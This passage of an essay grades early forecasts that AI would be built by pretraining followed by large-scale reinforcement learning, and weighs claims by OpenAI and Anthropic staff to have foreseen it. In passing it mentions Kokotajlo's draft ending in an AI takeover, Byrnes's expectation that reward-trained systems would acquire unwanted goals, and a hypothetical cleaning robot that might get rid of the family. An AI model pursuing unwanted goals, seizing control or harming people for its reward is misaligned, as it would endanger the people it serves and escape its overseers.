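The published story also has no transformative AI. In 2026 the economy is doing well, but AI has not yet accelerated its growth. After ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo added in a note that his median date for AGI had been about 2029 when he wrote the story, and that his unfinished draft for 2027 had ended in an AI takeover. The note is probably accurate, since the trends in the story point that way, but he published it more than a year after the forecast, so it deserves less credit than the August 2021 text.

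### How the scenario has been graded

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, from February 2025, is the fullest published grading of the forecast. It marks just over half of the predictions for 2022 to 2024 as right and reports an average correctness of 1.43 out of 2, although the marks in its table average 1.34. Arb's graders gave Asimov 0.82, but he was predicting an average of 36 years ahead. The 2025 grader thought the technical predictions were more accurate than the social ones and, if anything, too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

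The grader was most impressed by three predictions: that revenue would cover training costs within a year or so, that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, and that training compute would reach 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A reader pointed out that xAI had trained Grok-2 in 2024 with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the grader adopted this as a better comparison than the much smaller figure in the original grading. None of the three predictions is about training by reward, because the scenario's main statements on that subject fall in 2025 and 2026, which the grading didn't cover.

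The grader also used OpenAI's o3-mini to extract predictions from the text, but it missed the passage most relevant to reasoning models, about models that write notes to themselves and wander off. Automatic grading of old essays will tend to miss passages like this, because a model picks out statements that resemble predictions, and this one reads like a description of a fault.

The best evidence for the later years is Kokotajlo's own assessment in his 2026 interview with Asterisk. He said he had expected research on the game-playing agents of the 2010s to merge with research on language models, and that it had, "but not in that way". He called the idea that games would be the training ground "totally wrong". Developers had instead built environments with mathematics, programming and web research problems. He had not done the arithmetic on games. A model has to process a great many visual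 tokens to follow a video game, which is expensive, and few customers would pay extra for an assistant that can play Minecraft with them.

Daniel Kokotajlo was pleased with the order of events in *What 2026 looks like*, which went from predicting text to generating it, then to chains of reasoning, which he had called "notes to self", and then to agents. He said that he had simply asked what the obvious next step would be after each one, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He got the order right, but some of his dates were too early and others too late. In the discussion under the post, he admitted that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were. AI that could play Diplomacy well arrived three years earlier than he had forecast, and written reasoning that worked arrived about a year earlier.

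Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* is more generous. It says "He got it all right", then immediately lists exceptions: the American restrictions on chip exports to China, which came in 2022 rather than 2024, the date for Diplomacy, and the flood of AI propaganda, which didn't arrive. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, had just written *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Eli Lifland, another co-author of *AI 2027*, talked to the February 2025 grader, who then changed several marks, although Lifland hadn't checked them all and didn't endorse every score. So Kokotajlo or one of his co-authors was involved in every published grading discussed here. Their factual corrections look fair, but a grading by somebody who had expected a different path would be useful.

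### Specificity and independence

The four authors divide up the six claims like this:

| Claim | Christiano, 2016–17 | Branwen, 2019–20 | Ngo, 2020 | Kokotajlo, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | One example in passing, without reward | Met, but OpenAI had already done it | Broad training first, no reward stage specified | Met |
| Human reward | Met | Met, but again existing practice | No claim in the contrast | Partly met |
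| Checkable reward | Partly met: computed reward, no reasoning in words | No claim in the passages above | No claim in the contrast | Partly met: game results, with written notes described separately |
| Breadth | Partly met: one system that runs a company | Pretraining only | Pretraining only | Met by 2026 in the scenario |
| Scale | Large-scale reinforcement learning, but no pretraining to compare it with | Pretraining only | No claim in the contrast | Partly met: new abilities, no share of compute |
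| Consequence | Over 10% for prosaic AGI, and "significant chance" in 10–20 years if possible | AGI through scale, without a date | No date | Dated only afterwards |

Christiano is the only one who gave a probability, and it covers a much broader event than the hybrid path. Kokotajlo is the only one who gave years. He also deserves some credit for making his forecast the easiest to prove wrong, by naming a game and a date where the others wrote of "systems" and "components".

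These three authors had much the same expectation, but they didn't reach it separately, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five research problems about accidents with AI. Its six authors included Christiano and John Schulman of OpenAI, who later led the development of PPO. Christiano then joined OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team, as Filan (2021) noted when introducing him on AXRP. Christiano and Amodei also advised Cotra on her report.

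Branwen was not part of this group, but he ran its code, cited its papers and illustrated his essay with a chart of training compute adapted from one published by Amodei and others. He traced his general view to older advocates of scaling, such as Schmidhuber, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Sutskever. Kokotajlo took his figures for the falling cost of compute from Cotra, but assumed that costs would fall about 50% faster in the near term than she expected and that companies would be a little less willing to spend. He also named Christiano's stories about how AI might go wrong as a model for what he wanted to write, although he complained that they had no dates or numbers.

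The logarithmic rule can partly account for this, because once Cotra's report had made the hybrid path look likelier to a neutral observer, a forecaster who took the idea from it would earn fewer bits for repeating it. All four authors also drew on the same few public results. GPT-3 is central to what Branwen, Ngo and Kokotajlo wrote, and anyone who found it impressive in 2020 was likely to predict that pretraining would come first.

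The authors disagreed mainly about the second stage, reinforcement learning, so they were less likely to be copying one another there. In 2016 Christiano thought that reinforcement learning would contribute more than pretraining, while Branwen wanted to remove it from the one system he had tried it on. Kokotajlo expected it to turn chatbots into agents by training them on games. None of the three named school mathematics or unit tests as the place to start, although Cotra had mentioned unit tests in 2020 and OpenAI was working on both by 2021.

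## What rival forecasts expected instead

Christiano, Branwen and Kokotajlo differed over how much reinforcement learning would add to a pretrained network. Other researchers doubted that AI would need both pretraining and reinforcement learning, or expected a design that combined prediction and reward differently. The people who identified the hybrid path deserve more credit the stronger these researchers' reasons looked in 2020 and 2021.

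### Reward alone

In the 2021 paper "Reward is enough", David Silver, one of the scientists behind AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup that an agent's effort to maximize its reward explains every ability we count as intelligence.

The best-known example in "Reward Is Enough" (2021) is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To keep the kitchen clean, the robot has to tell dirty plates from clean ones, handle them without breaking them and remember where they go. It also has to use conversations to predict mess, and persuade small children to make less of it. A simple goal in a rich enough environment therefore requires perception, memory, language and social skill, and nobody has to design a separate objective for each. AlphaGo Zero had already shown that a program could learn everything it needed to know about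 Go from a reward for winning.

This argument covers what a successful robot would have to be able to do, but it doesn't show that a robot that starts out knowing nothing would become successful. Sutton accepted the distinction in an AIhub interview, *What is AI?* (2021): "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." He expected an agent to build models of the world as it learned, and thought the reward specified the problem well enough to make it do so. Read this way, the hypothesis is compatible with starting from human data and isn't a forecast about training methods.

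Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objected to the kitchen example on practical grounds. He argued that a robot that cared only about cleanliness might get rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. It could perhaps learn by trial and error what a spotless glass looks like, but only after many attempts, with a person always there to judge them. He wrote that showing it good examples would be faster but would bring human intelligence into the learning. Although he meant this as an objection, it is close to the practical argument for the hybrid path.

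Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, objected to combining every goal into one number. Suppose a household robot has three options. Option A scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for leaving the family in peace, option B scores the reverse, and option C scores 4 on both. If cleanliness has weight w and peace has weight 1 − w, A earns 10w and B earns 10(1 − w). One of these is always at least 5, while C always earns 4, so no choice of weights makes the robot pick the compromise. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores would pick it, so this example counts only against weighted sums. Vamplew and colleagues did support the hypothesis that reward is enough on another point, citing experiments in which agents trained by reward developed languages with parts that combine as words do. But developing such a language would not teach the agents English or anything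 people have written down.

The claim in "Reward is enough" that has aged worst is that language "arises from the pursuit of reward". The systems that came to lead the field learned language through prediction, and training on reward came later. The paper's hypothesis could still be true, since it held that reward would be sufficient, not that it was the only way. But the paper was a poor guide to the next five years. By 2025 Silver and Sutton, who had co-written it, had conceded a good deal. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they credited large language models with "a sweeping level of generality". In a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, they wrote that developers had managed without much of classical reinforcement learning because human judges had stood in for the machine's own estimates of value and "strong priors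 from human data reduced the reliance on exploration". They suspected that the field had discarded something valuable in the process.

Silver and Sutton forecast that a new generation of agents would become superhuman "by learning predominantly from experience", and they could still prove right. Silver has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion to build a "superlearner" that doesn't depend on large human datasets, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026). *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) describes the company's plan as reaching superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used on games. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab, whose agents are to learn continually from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports his view that language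 models represent about a quarter of intelligence. The funding shows that investors find the idea credible, but a general system trained this way that beat the pretrained ones would be much better evidence.

### Prediction alone

GPT-3 persuaded some people that pretraining alone might be enough. "Developmental Stages of GPTs", a post from July 2020, argued that larger GPTs might reach AGI without another breakthrough. A network that learns to predict one token at a time might never learn to plan, and the post proposed training over a longer horizon to address this.

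The best argument for this view is that predicting text well means modelling whatever produced it. A network can guess from grammar alone that "the" comes next, but it has to do the arithmetic to predict the last line of a worked sum. It has to know some chess to predict a strong player's next move in a written record of a game. If text contains traces of most things people can do, a network that keeps getting better at prediction will have to learn most of them, and models were still improving with size at GPT-3's scale. Even Branwen admitted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the continuing gains had surprised "most (including myself)".

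*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* collected remarks that show how seriously people took scaling by itself. One issue of an AI safety newsletter was titled "The scaling hypothesis: a plan for building AGI". In July 2021 Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who later worked at Anthropic, wrote that the deadline for making such systems safe "might be very early indeed". Another writer defined the strong form of the hypothesis as the view that developers need only scale one architecture, which might already exist. *Building AGI Using Language Models* suggested a slightly different approach, using what a language model knows about the world to build a first, crude AGI. One reader replied that verbal feedback could also serve as a reward for training agents, which roughly describes the second stage, large-scale reinforcement learning.

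The proposal for a longer horizon is less of a change than it sounds. The probability that a network gives to a whole passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn, so

log P(x₁, …, xₙ) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The right-hand side is the ordinary pretraining objective. If a person wrote the passage, training on whole passages has the same optimum as training on next tokens, though it might help a network of limited size learn in a better order. The horizon matters once the network writes the passage itself and something scores the result. This is reinforcement learning, and Ranzato's team had done it with translations in 2015. Anyone who followed the proposal through would have arrived at the hybrid path.

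The strong form of this view was wrong as a forecast of what the leading developers would do. They added a reward stage even to models they were still making larger. Since o1, the best models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index have risen more than twice as fast as those of models without reasoning training. The comparison is slightly biased against training on prediction alone, because developers moved much of their effort to reasoning at the same time.

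A weaker form of this forecast has held up, because prediction can teach a model to reason at length once another model has written the examples. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning learned this way from examples written by o3-mini, and Microsoft added a short reinforcement learning stage only for a variant, Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Nobody has tested at the necessary scale whether a large enough network could learn the same skill from human text alone, and there is little reason to do so when cheaper methods are available.

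### A different kind of reinforcement learning

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, thought that prediction would fall short and that reward would have to drive the system. In 2020 he wrote *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (the transformer is the type of network behind GPT-3). He gave his confidence as "very low", nearly deleted the post, and added a note in 2023 warning readers not to assume he still agreed with it. His main idea was that people understand things by searching among mental models until one fits, as when a camouflaged animal suddenly becomes visible after a minute of staring. He thought a transformer only approximates that search, and he suspected three weaknesses:

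- It would need far more examples than a person to learn a new concept permanently.
- It has a fixed number of layers, so it can't get a better answer by thinking for longer.
- Its imitation of the search would break down in unfamiliar situations.

Reasoning models removed the second weakness. A model makes another pass through all its layers for every token it writes, and each pass can use the tokens written before it. By Byrnes's count GPT-3 had 96 layers, so an answer of 5,000 tokens would run through 480,000 layers in sequence. A single pass does set a limit, as Byrnes said, but that limit was not "all you can ever get". His criticism about the first weakness has held up better. A model can use an explanation in its context, as he said it could, but its parameters don't change while people use it. Specialists now commonly complain about this. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David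 Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left to found a company because he considers continual learning one of the last missing pieces.

In the 2020 post, Byrnes also noted in passing that GPT-3 had no reward signal. He called this "plausibly very important", but saw it as something OpenAI hadn't got round to yet rather than a fundamental limitation. OpenAI had in fact trained GPT-2 on human judgements the year before.

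By March 2021, Byrnes's forecast centred on reward. In *My AGI Threat Model*, he expected a system with a world model that learns to predict, a value function that estimates how good a situation is, and a planner that consults both to choose actions. All three start with random weights and learn together in a single, "ridiculously-long" run, until the system has worked out common sense for itself. They keep learning after people start using the system. A separate piece of ordinary code calculates the reward.

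He had two main reasons. Such a system would extend MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game and plans with it. He also thought the human brain works in roughly this way, which would prove that the approach can succeed, "whereas all other paths are more uncertain". In *A case for AGI safety research far in advance*, posted a day later, he called this the path he found most plausible. The argument from the brain shows that some system of this kind can be intelligent, but not that engineers will build one first, and they already had a working language model.

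One detail of Byrnes's forecast proved accurate. He expected that even when the learning parts were getting very good, most people would still be using very simple rewards, such as "get correct answers on these math problems". He gave this example of a checkable reward seven months before Cobbe's team at OpenAI published its verifiers and more than three years before o1. He thought researchers would later try rewards such as human approval of the system's text, but developers started with approval. He also predicted that systems trained on the simple rewards would have goals nobody wanted and would be unsuitable for consumer products. Companies have nonetheless sold reasoning models to the public, probably because pretraining and human reward had already made the models behave acceptably.

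In 2025 Byrnes said he had argued since about 2020 that self-supervised learning would only go so far and that powerful abilities would require reinforcement learning. He said the rise of training on checkable rewards arguably bore this out "in a small way". The texts from before 2022 support his account of what he had argued, though the 2020 post does so only weakly. Developers did need to train on rewards to get reliable long reasoning, and people who thought prediction alone would be enough had not expected that.

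But reinforcement learning came back without the agent he had described. DeepSeek applied reward directly to a pretrained network, with no separate planner and no value function to guide the training, and the network drew its common sense from text people had written. Byrnes's own later estimate of where the ability of language models comes from makes the vindication smaller still. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he gave made-up but plausible probabilities that a model produces a correct proof of some difficult theorem:

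| Point in training | Probability of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After reward based on human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| After checkable rewards | 30% | 4.9 |

Byrnes concluded that about 99% of a language model's competence comes from imitating people, though his figures, 156 bits out of 164, give 95%. Bits are also a strange measure of usefulness, because the last eight turn a model that almost always fails into one that succeeds nearly a third of the time. Still, someone who credits reward with 1% of the result can hardly present its success as strong confirmation that reward is what matters, so his phrase "in a small way" is about right. He allowed that the proportions might change if training on checkable rewards grew enough.

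Byrnes still expects a shift to systems like the one he described, and thinks it will be larger than the move to transformers. LeCun's rival design uses a world model to plan actions that reduce a cost function. Neither forecast has a deadline, so either could still prove right about later systems.

### Specialised services and recorded data

In "Reframing Superintelligence" (2019), Eric Drexler argued that AI would develop as a growing collection of services, each built for a bounded task, including the task of developing new services. Together they could do anything a general agent could, without anyone having to build one. So far, a single general model has taken over many of the jobs he would have given to separate systems. His forecast better matches how companies sell AI, since users typically give a model one bounded task, and specialisation is still useful in some areas, as with Cursor's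 coding model. His point about automating AI research doesn't depend on the rest of his forecast, because a general model can do that work too.

Sergey Levine and others hoped to combine learning from large datasets and learning from reward in a single stage. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Levine, Kumar and colleagues reviewed methods that learn to act from existing records, without making any new attempts. They hoped these methods would turn large datasets into "powerful decision making engines". The approach remains a reasonable bet wherever trials are dangerous or slow, as in medicine or driving. But a wrong answer to a mathematics problem harms nobody, so language model developers could let their networks make millions of new attempts.

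### How many paths were open

No survey from 2020 or 2021 asked specialists which training method would win, so the shares below are rough guesses. They are the probabilities that a neutral, well-informed observer might have given at the end of 2020 for each method producing the leading general-purpose systems of 2025.

| Method | Who expected or favoured it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, with a small reward stage or none | Supporters of scaling GPT-3 | 30% |
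| Pretraining, then large-scale reinforcement learning on the same network | The forecasters of the hybrid path | 15% |
| Separate modules for prediction and action | Byrnes, LeCun | 15% |
| Some method nobody had yet described | Many academics | 15% |
| Reward from scratch in rich environments | Readers who took "Reward is enough" as a plan | 10% |
| Many specialised systems | Drexler | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning from recorded data | Levine and colleagues | 5% |

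One way to count the paths is to find how many equally likely options would leave an observer just as uncertain. That number is 2 to the power of −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each path's share. Here it is 2^2.63, or about six.

With these shares, a forecaster who was certain of the hybrid path would have scored log₂(1/0.15), or 2.7 bits. Suppose the observer split the first row's share evenly between a small reward stage and none. A forecaster who was certain only that some reward stage would follow pretraining would then have scored log₂(1/0.30), or 1.7 bits. Predicting that this stage would become large therefore added one bit.

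The 15% could easily be wrong. By the end of 2021 OpenAI had used human reward on GPT-3 and was checking its answers to mathematics problems with a program, so 25% might be fairer for that date, and the same certainty would then have scored only 2 bits. An observer's estimate would also have depended on the people around them. Enthusiasm for GPT-3 was so high on the forums where Byrnes was writing that he felt he had to argue that it was even worth asking whether scaling would suffice. The Cambridge student who later criticised Cotra's scenario reported that most academics expected AGI to need several more breakthroughs. An observer on those forums would have put most of the probability in the top row, an academic would have put most of it in the fourth, and neither would have had much left for the hybrid path.

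## Plans inside the laboratories, and credit claimed afterwards

An outside observer who gave the hybrid path a 15% chance at the end of 2020 could read only what the laboratories had published. Laboratory staff also saw memos, budgets and early results, and several have since said they knew where the field was going. Some of these claims rest on dated documents and others on testimony given years later. The later testimony is weaker because the witnesses know how things turned out, but it counts for more if they admit to having been wrong at the time. A laboratory's work can also be evidence of a plan if the work would make little sense without one.

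### Amodei's "big blob of compute"

Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he left to start Anthropic. He says that in 2017 he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and in 2026 he described it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The hypothesis is that clever new techniques matter very little, and that a few basic things decide how capable an AI system becomes. Amodei thinks he listed seven. The first five were:

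1. how much computing the developers use
2. how much data they have
3. how good and how varied the data are
4. how long they train the system
5. whether the training objective can "scale to the moon"

The last two concerned keeping the numbers inside the network stable during training.

For the fifth item, Amodei gave Patel two examples, the pretraining objective and the reinforcement learning objective. He included both the checkable rewards of mathematics and programming and the more subjective rewards of RLHF under reinforcement learning. Amodei was speaking from memory, and he neither quoted the memo nor said where to find it, but it was remarkably far-sighted if it contained all of this in 2017. He also illustrated the rewards with what "you see" today, so the examples may be a 2026 explanation of a line that said only that the objective must scale.

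The memo's date is also uncertain. Amodei said that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote it, but OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018, and Branwen, writing in May 2020, also dated the memo to two years earlier. Amodei may have meant the work on GPT-1 inside OpenAI, which he says was under way in 2017. The one-year difference matters little, because by then he had already helped write the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. That paper is public and dated, so it is better evidence than the memo is that he took learned rewards seriously.

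By his own account, the memo covered robotics and game-playing as well as language models. He told Patel that, since then, developers have come to see "a pre-training phase and then an RL phase on top of that", so he doesn't claim to have written down the order of the two stages. The memo's list of two objectives that could scale would have fitted just as well if pretraining alone or reinforcement learning from scratch had won. In the rough shares for the end of 2020, those two paths and the hybrid path add up to 55%. Someone certain that one of the three would win would have scored log₂(1/0.55), or about 0.9 bits, compared with 2.7 bits for someone certain of the hybrid path.

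The memo's name, at least, is older than reasoning models such as o1. In an interview with Amodei three years earlier, Patel had asked why a system becomes intelligent if you "throw big blobs of compute at a wide enough distribution of data". Branwen wrote in a forum comment in 2023 that the "big blob of compute" had aged well. Patel's question contains the first and third items on the list, but neither remark mentions a training objective, which is the part that bears on the hybrid path. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the later interview, rejects the idea that the account is a "retcon", a story rewritten to fit later events. That seems right for the general idea about scale.

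Amodei has also made a narrower claim, saying in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that he and a group at OpenAI were "among the first to recognize" scaling in 2019 and 2020. He told Patel that when he first saw it in 2019, he gave it perhaps a 50% chance of working out, much more than other people did. By that he apparently meant it would lead to AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a data center", so the forecast can't be judged yet.

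### Sutskever's note of December 2020

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, left a much better document. On 30 December 2020 a newsletter published several researchers' hopes for the coming year, including his, which can be read in full in Sutskever (2020), *Ilya Sutskever: OpenAI’s co-founder on building multimodal AI models*. He expected language models to "become aware of the visual world" in 2021, and hoped that learning from images as well as text would make them smarter. He then described RLHF. Because GPT-3 absorbs whatever is in its training data, including behaviour nobody wants it to imitate, OpenAI would have the model produce many different behaviours and have people judge each one as desirable or undesirable.

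Sutskever called RLHF a new method that OpenAI had developed, although it dated from 2017 and OpenAI had already used it on GPT-2. So his note meets the claims about order and human reward but deserves little credit for them. It deserves more for its breadth, because OpenAI's published results covered single tasks such as summarising, whereas Sutskever wanted to "give the model a task" and get back something nobody had to check or edit. That is roughly what OpenAI tried to sell thirteen months later as InstructGPT.

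In the note, Sutskever reported that models learn "very quickly" from feedback and need only a modest number of human interactions, which suggests reinforcement learning on a small scale. He mostly credited images with making models smarter and feedback with making them safer, though he ended by presenting the two together as a path to models that are "more powerful but also more trustworthy". A reader in 2021 would have expected something like ChatGPT, but would have had no reason to expect that reinforcement learning would one day use as much computing as pretraining.

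### The project called GPT-Zero

Sutskever may have had larger ambitions for reinforcement learning than he published. On 22 November 2023, the news site The Information reported a breakthrough at OpenAI, a model called Q* that could solve mathematics problems it hadn't seen before. According to the article, the model came out of a project that Sutskever had started in 2021 called GPT-Zero, an allusion to AlphaZero. The team hypothesized that a language model might make academic breakthroughs if it had more time and computing power to produce its answers. OpenAI declined to comment.

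AlphaZero learns by expert iteration, but the hypothesis that The Information reported covers only the search half of that method. This is the extra computing a model does when answering, which researchers call test-time compute. The name suggests that the team also meant to train the model on what the search found, but this is weak evidence.

Public work from 2021 is consistent with the report. The presenter of the video _Q* - Clues to the Puzzle?_ read out a passage in which The Information gave Łukasz Kaiser a key role in GPT-Zero, and pointed out that Kaiser had also co-written OpenAI's 2021 paper on verifiers. Having a verifier choose among 100 solutions is a simple way to spend more computing on an answer. But OpenAI could have produced that paper without a larger plan, and the same is true of GPT-f, its 2020 theorem prover. The idea of trading computing during training for computing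 during use was also public. In April 2021 the researcher Andy Jones published a study of the board game Hex in which more computing during play could replace computing during training, at a rate that The Decoder's _Q*, AGI and a briefly unemployed CEO_ gives as nearly one to one.

The best witness is Noam Brown, who built programs that play poker and Diplomacy, joined OpenAI in 2023 and helped develop o1. He gave his account in 2025, in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. In late 2021, he told Sutskever over a meal that AGI was a long way off, because language models lacked a general way to reason and finding one would take a long time. Sutskever agreed that they needed one but thought that "maybe it's not that hard". Brown says he was wrong about the difficulty. He also says that after joining OpenAI he read Sutskever's internal documents from 2021,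 2022 and "even earlier", and that they showed a clear vision of what was needed.

Brown's story is more credible because he came off worse in the conversation he describes, and because he didn't yet work for OpenAI, whose foresight he praises. But he told it after o1 had succeeded, when he was an OpenAI employee. He said that Sutskever and others had been working on reinforcement learning with some success, but he didn't confirm the name GPT-Zero, which the hosts called a rumour.

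Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, goes further in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* (2025). He says the roadmap was "fairly obvious internally" in 2020, when GPT-3 had just finished training. OpenAI would scale up pretraining, add images and eventually build a model that could use a computer, and it was already starting experiments with test-time compute. He says work on reasoning began in earnest in 2021. To support part of this, he describes two people who worked on computer use together at OpenAI before one left for Anthropic and the other stayed and developed OpenAI's Operator. Both companies eventually released such a product. A shared plan from before the split would explain that well, although companies also copy one another.

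"Obvious" is probably too strong a word for the reasoning part. Brown recalls a lot of debate at OpenAI about what the missing ingredient was. Many of his colleagues were interested in reinforcement learning because they expected to run out of data, and weren't thinking of longer answers. He wasn't convinced the method would work until about October or November 2023. Even then, one colleague thought the company was making too much of it, and changed their mind only after moving to a competitor and seeing how people there reacted to o1.

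The delay doesn't count heavily against Sutskever. Brown thinks extra time to reason helps only a model that is already fairly capable, and would have done almost nothing for GPT-2. If he is right, a sound plan made in 2021 could easily have produced disappointing results until pretrained models improved. A proper test would be to train a reasoning model from GPT-3 with today's methods, which nobody has done.

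### Verdicts from 2023 to 2026

People have been giving credit since the first rumours of Q*. Understanding AI's _The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q* project_, by a journalist who had no inside sources, guessed from published papers that OpenAI was combining language models with search like AlphaGo's, and ideally training the result by reinforcement learning. The guess was good, but it overestimated the role of explicit search, since DeepSeek's R1 simply writes one long chain of reasoning. The article correctly identified the need for a way to check answers automatically, at a time when OpenAI had recently paid people to label 800,000 reasoning steps. LeCun guessed that Q* was an attempt at planning, and that OpenAI had hired Brown for that purpose.

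In the same 2023 forum comment, Branwen wrote, "Everyone except Shane Legg was wrong about DL [deep learning] prospects & timing," and counted himself among those who got the timing wrong. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had expected deep learning to reach human level in the mid-2020s. By Branwen's account, he was right partly for the wrong reasons. Legg relied half on the growth of computing power and half on discoveries about the brain, which DeepMind would combine with reinforcement learning, and DeepMind later abandoned most of that work. Branwen described Amodei as a relative latecomer who had published little. He said that in 2013 Amodei thought neural networks probably wouldn't develop goals of their own, or that people could easily confine them to answering questions.

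The comment is about neural networks in general and predates o1, so it doesn't settle who foresaw pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. It mentions LeCun only to complain that he denied language models could act as agents, although he was "the cherry-on-top guy". This gives his cake analogy some credit for including a reward stage, but the main complaint is that he ignored that stage. The comment doesn't mention Cotra or Kokotajlo. Scott Alexander later praised Kokotajlo in Astral Codex Ten for the whole scenario, not for the training method. People have been readier to claim credit for the method themselves than to give it to others. Schmidhuber linked R1 to his own papers, and Byrnes claimed credit for part of the method.

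Looking back, Brown credits AlphaGo rather than a forecaster. He sees language models following the path of that system, which first learned from human games and then gained a great deal from computation during play. He doubts that they can take the next step and improve through self-play, because self-play leads towards a strategy that no opponent can beat on average in a two-player zero-sum game, and mathematics has no opponent.

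Another forum commenter anticipated this kind of retrospective, writing that if OpenAI had found something simple, people would rush to dig up obscure earlier work and say "we knew it all along", however hard the idea had been to find.

### Plans, forecasts and money

Predictions by laboratory staff can be read as announcements of what they were going to build. Sutskever's note said that the next generation of models would generate images from text, and six days later OpenAI announced DALL·E, a model that did this. Kaiser said in a talk that developers were still only prompting models to reason step by step, and that "some learning" might be needed. This sounded like a forecast, but he worked at the company that was trying to make models learn to reason this way.

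A laboratory can choose which method to try, but it can't ensure that the method works. A company that spends heavily on one method is betting that it will beat the others and loses money if it is wrong, whereas Christiano, Cotra and Kokotajlo risked only their reputations.

The size of a bet affects how much it shows about what a company expects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs $20 million and would be worth $1 billion if it succeeded. It is worth funding at any probability of success above 2%, so a company that funds it may still expect it to fail. But a company that takes most of its computing away from an equally valuable rival method must think the new method is more likely to succeed. Brown says that while OpenAI's researchers were looking for the missing ingredient, the vast majority of its resources went to scaling up pretraining. Reinforcement learning used only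 a very small share of the computing behind InstructGPT. OpenAI's spending up to January 2022 was therefore a forecast that pretraining would matter most, with a small side bet on reinforcement learning.

The decision to commit large resources came after Brown and others saw their results in late 2023. He describes it as controversial because other projects had to give up those resources. The decision put resources behind a good forecast, made when o1 was still almost a year away and staff who had seen the results disagreed about them. But the forecast came nearly two years after InstructGPT, and the people who made it had evidence that no outsider could see.

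Spending money on a method doesn't guarantee that it will work, as DeepMind's investment in ideas from neuroscience showed. But if the method does work, a laboratory's demonstration can help the forecast come true by persuading others to adopt it. OpenAI's demonstration was a large part of the reason that others adopted reinforcement learning. Brown's former colleague reported that the competitor changed its whole research agenda after o1 came out.
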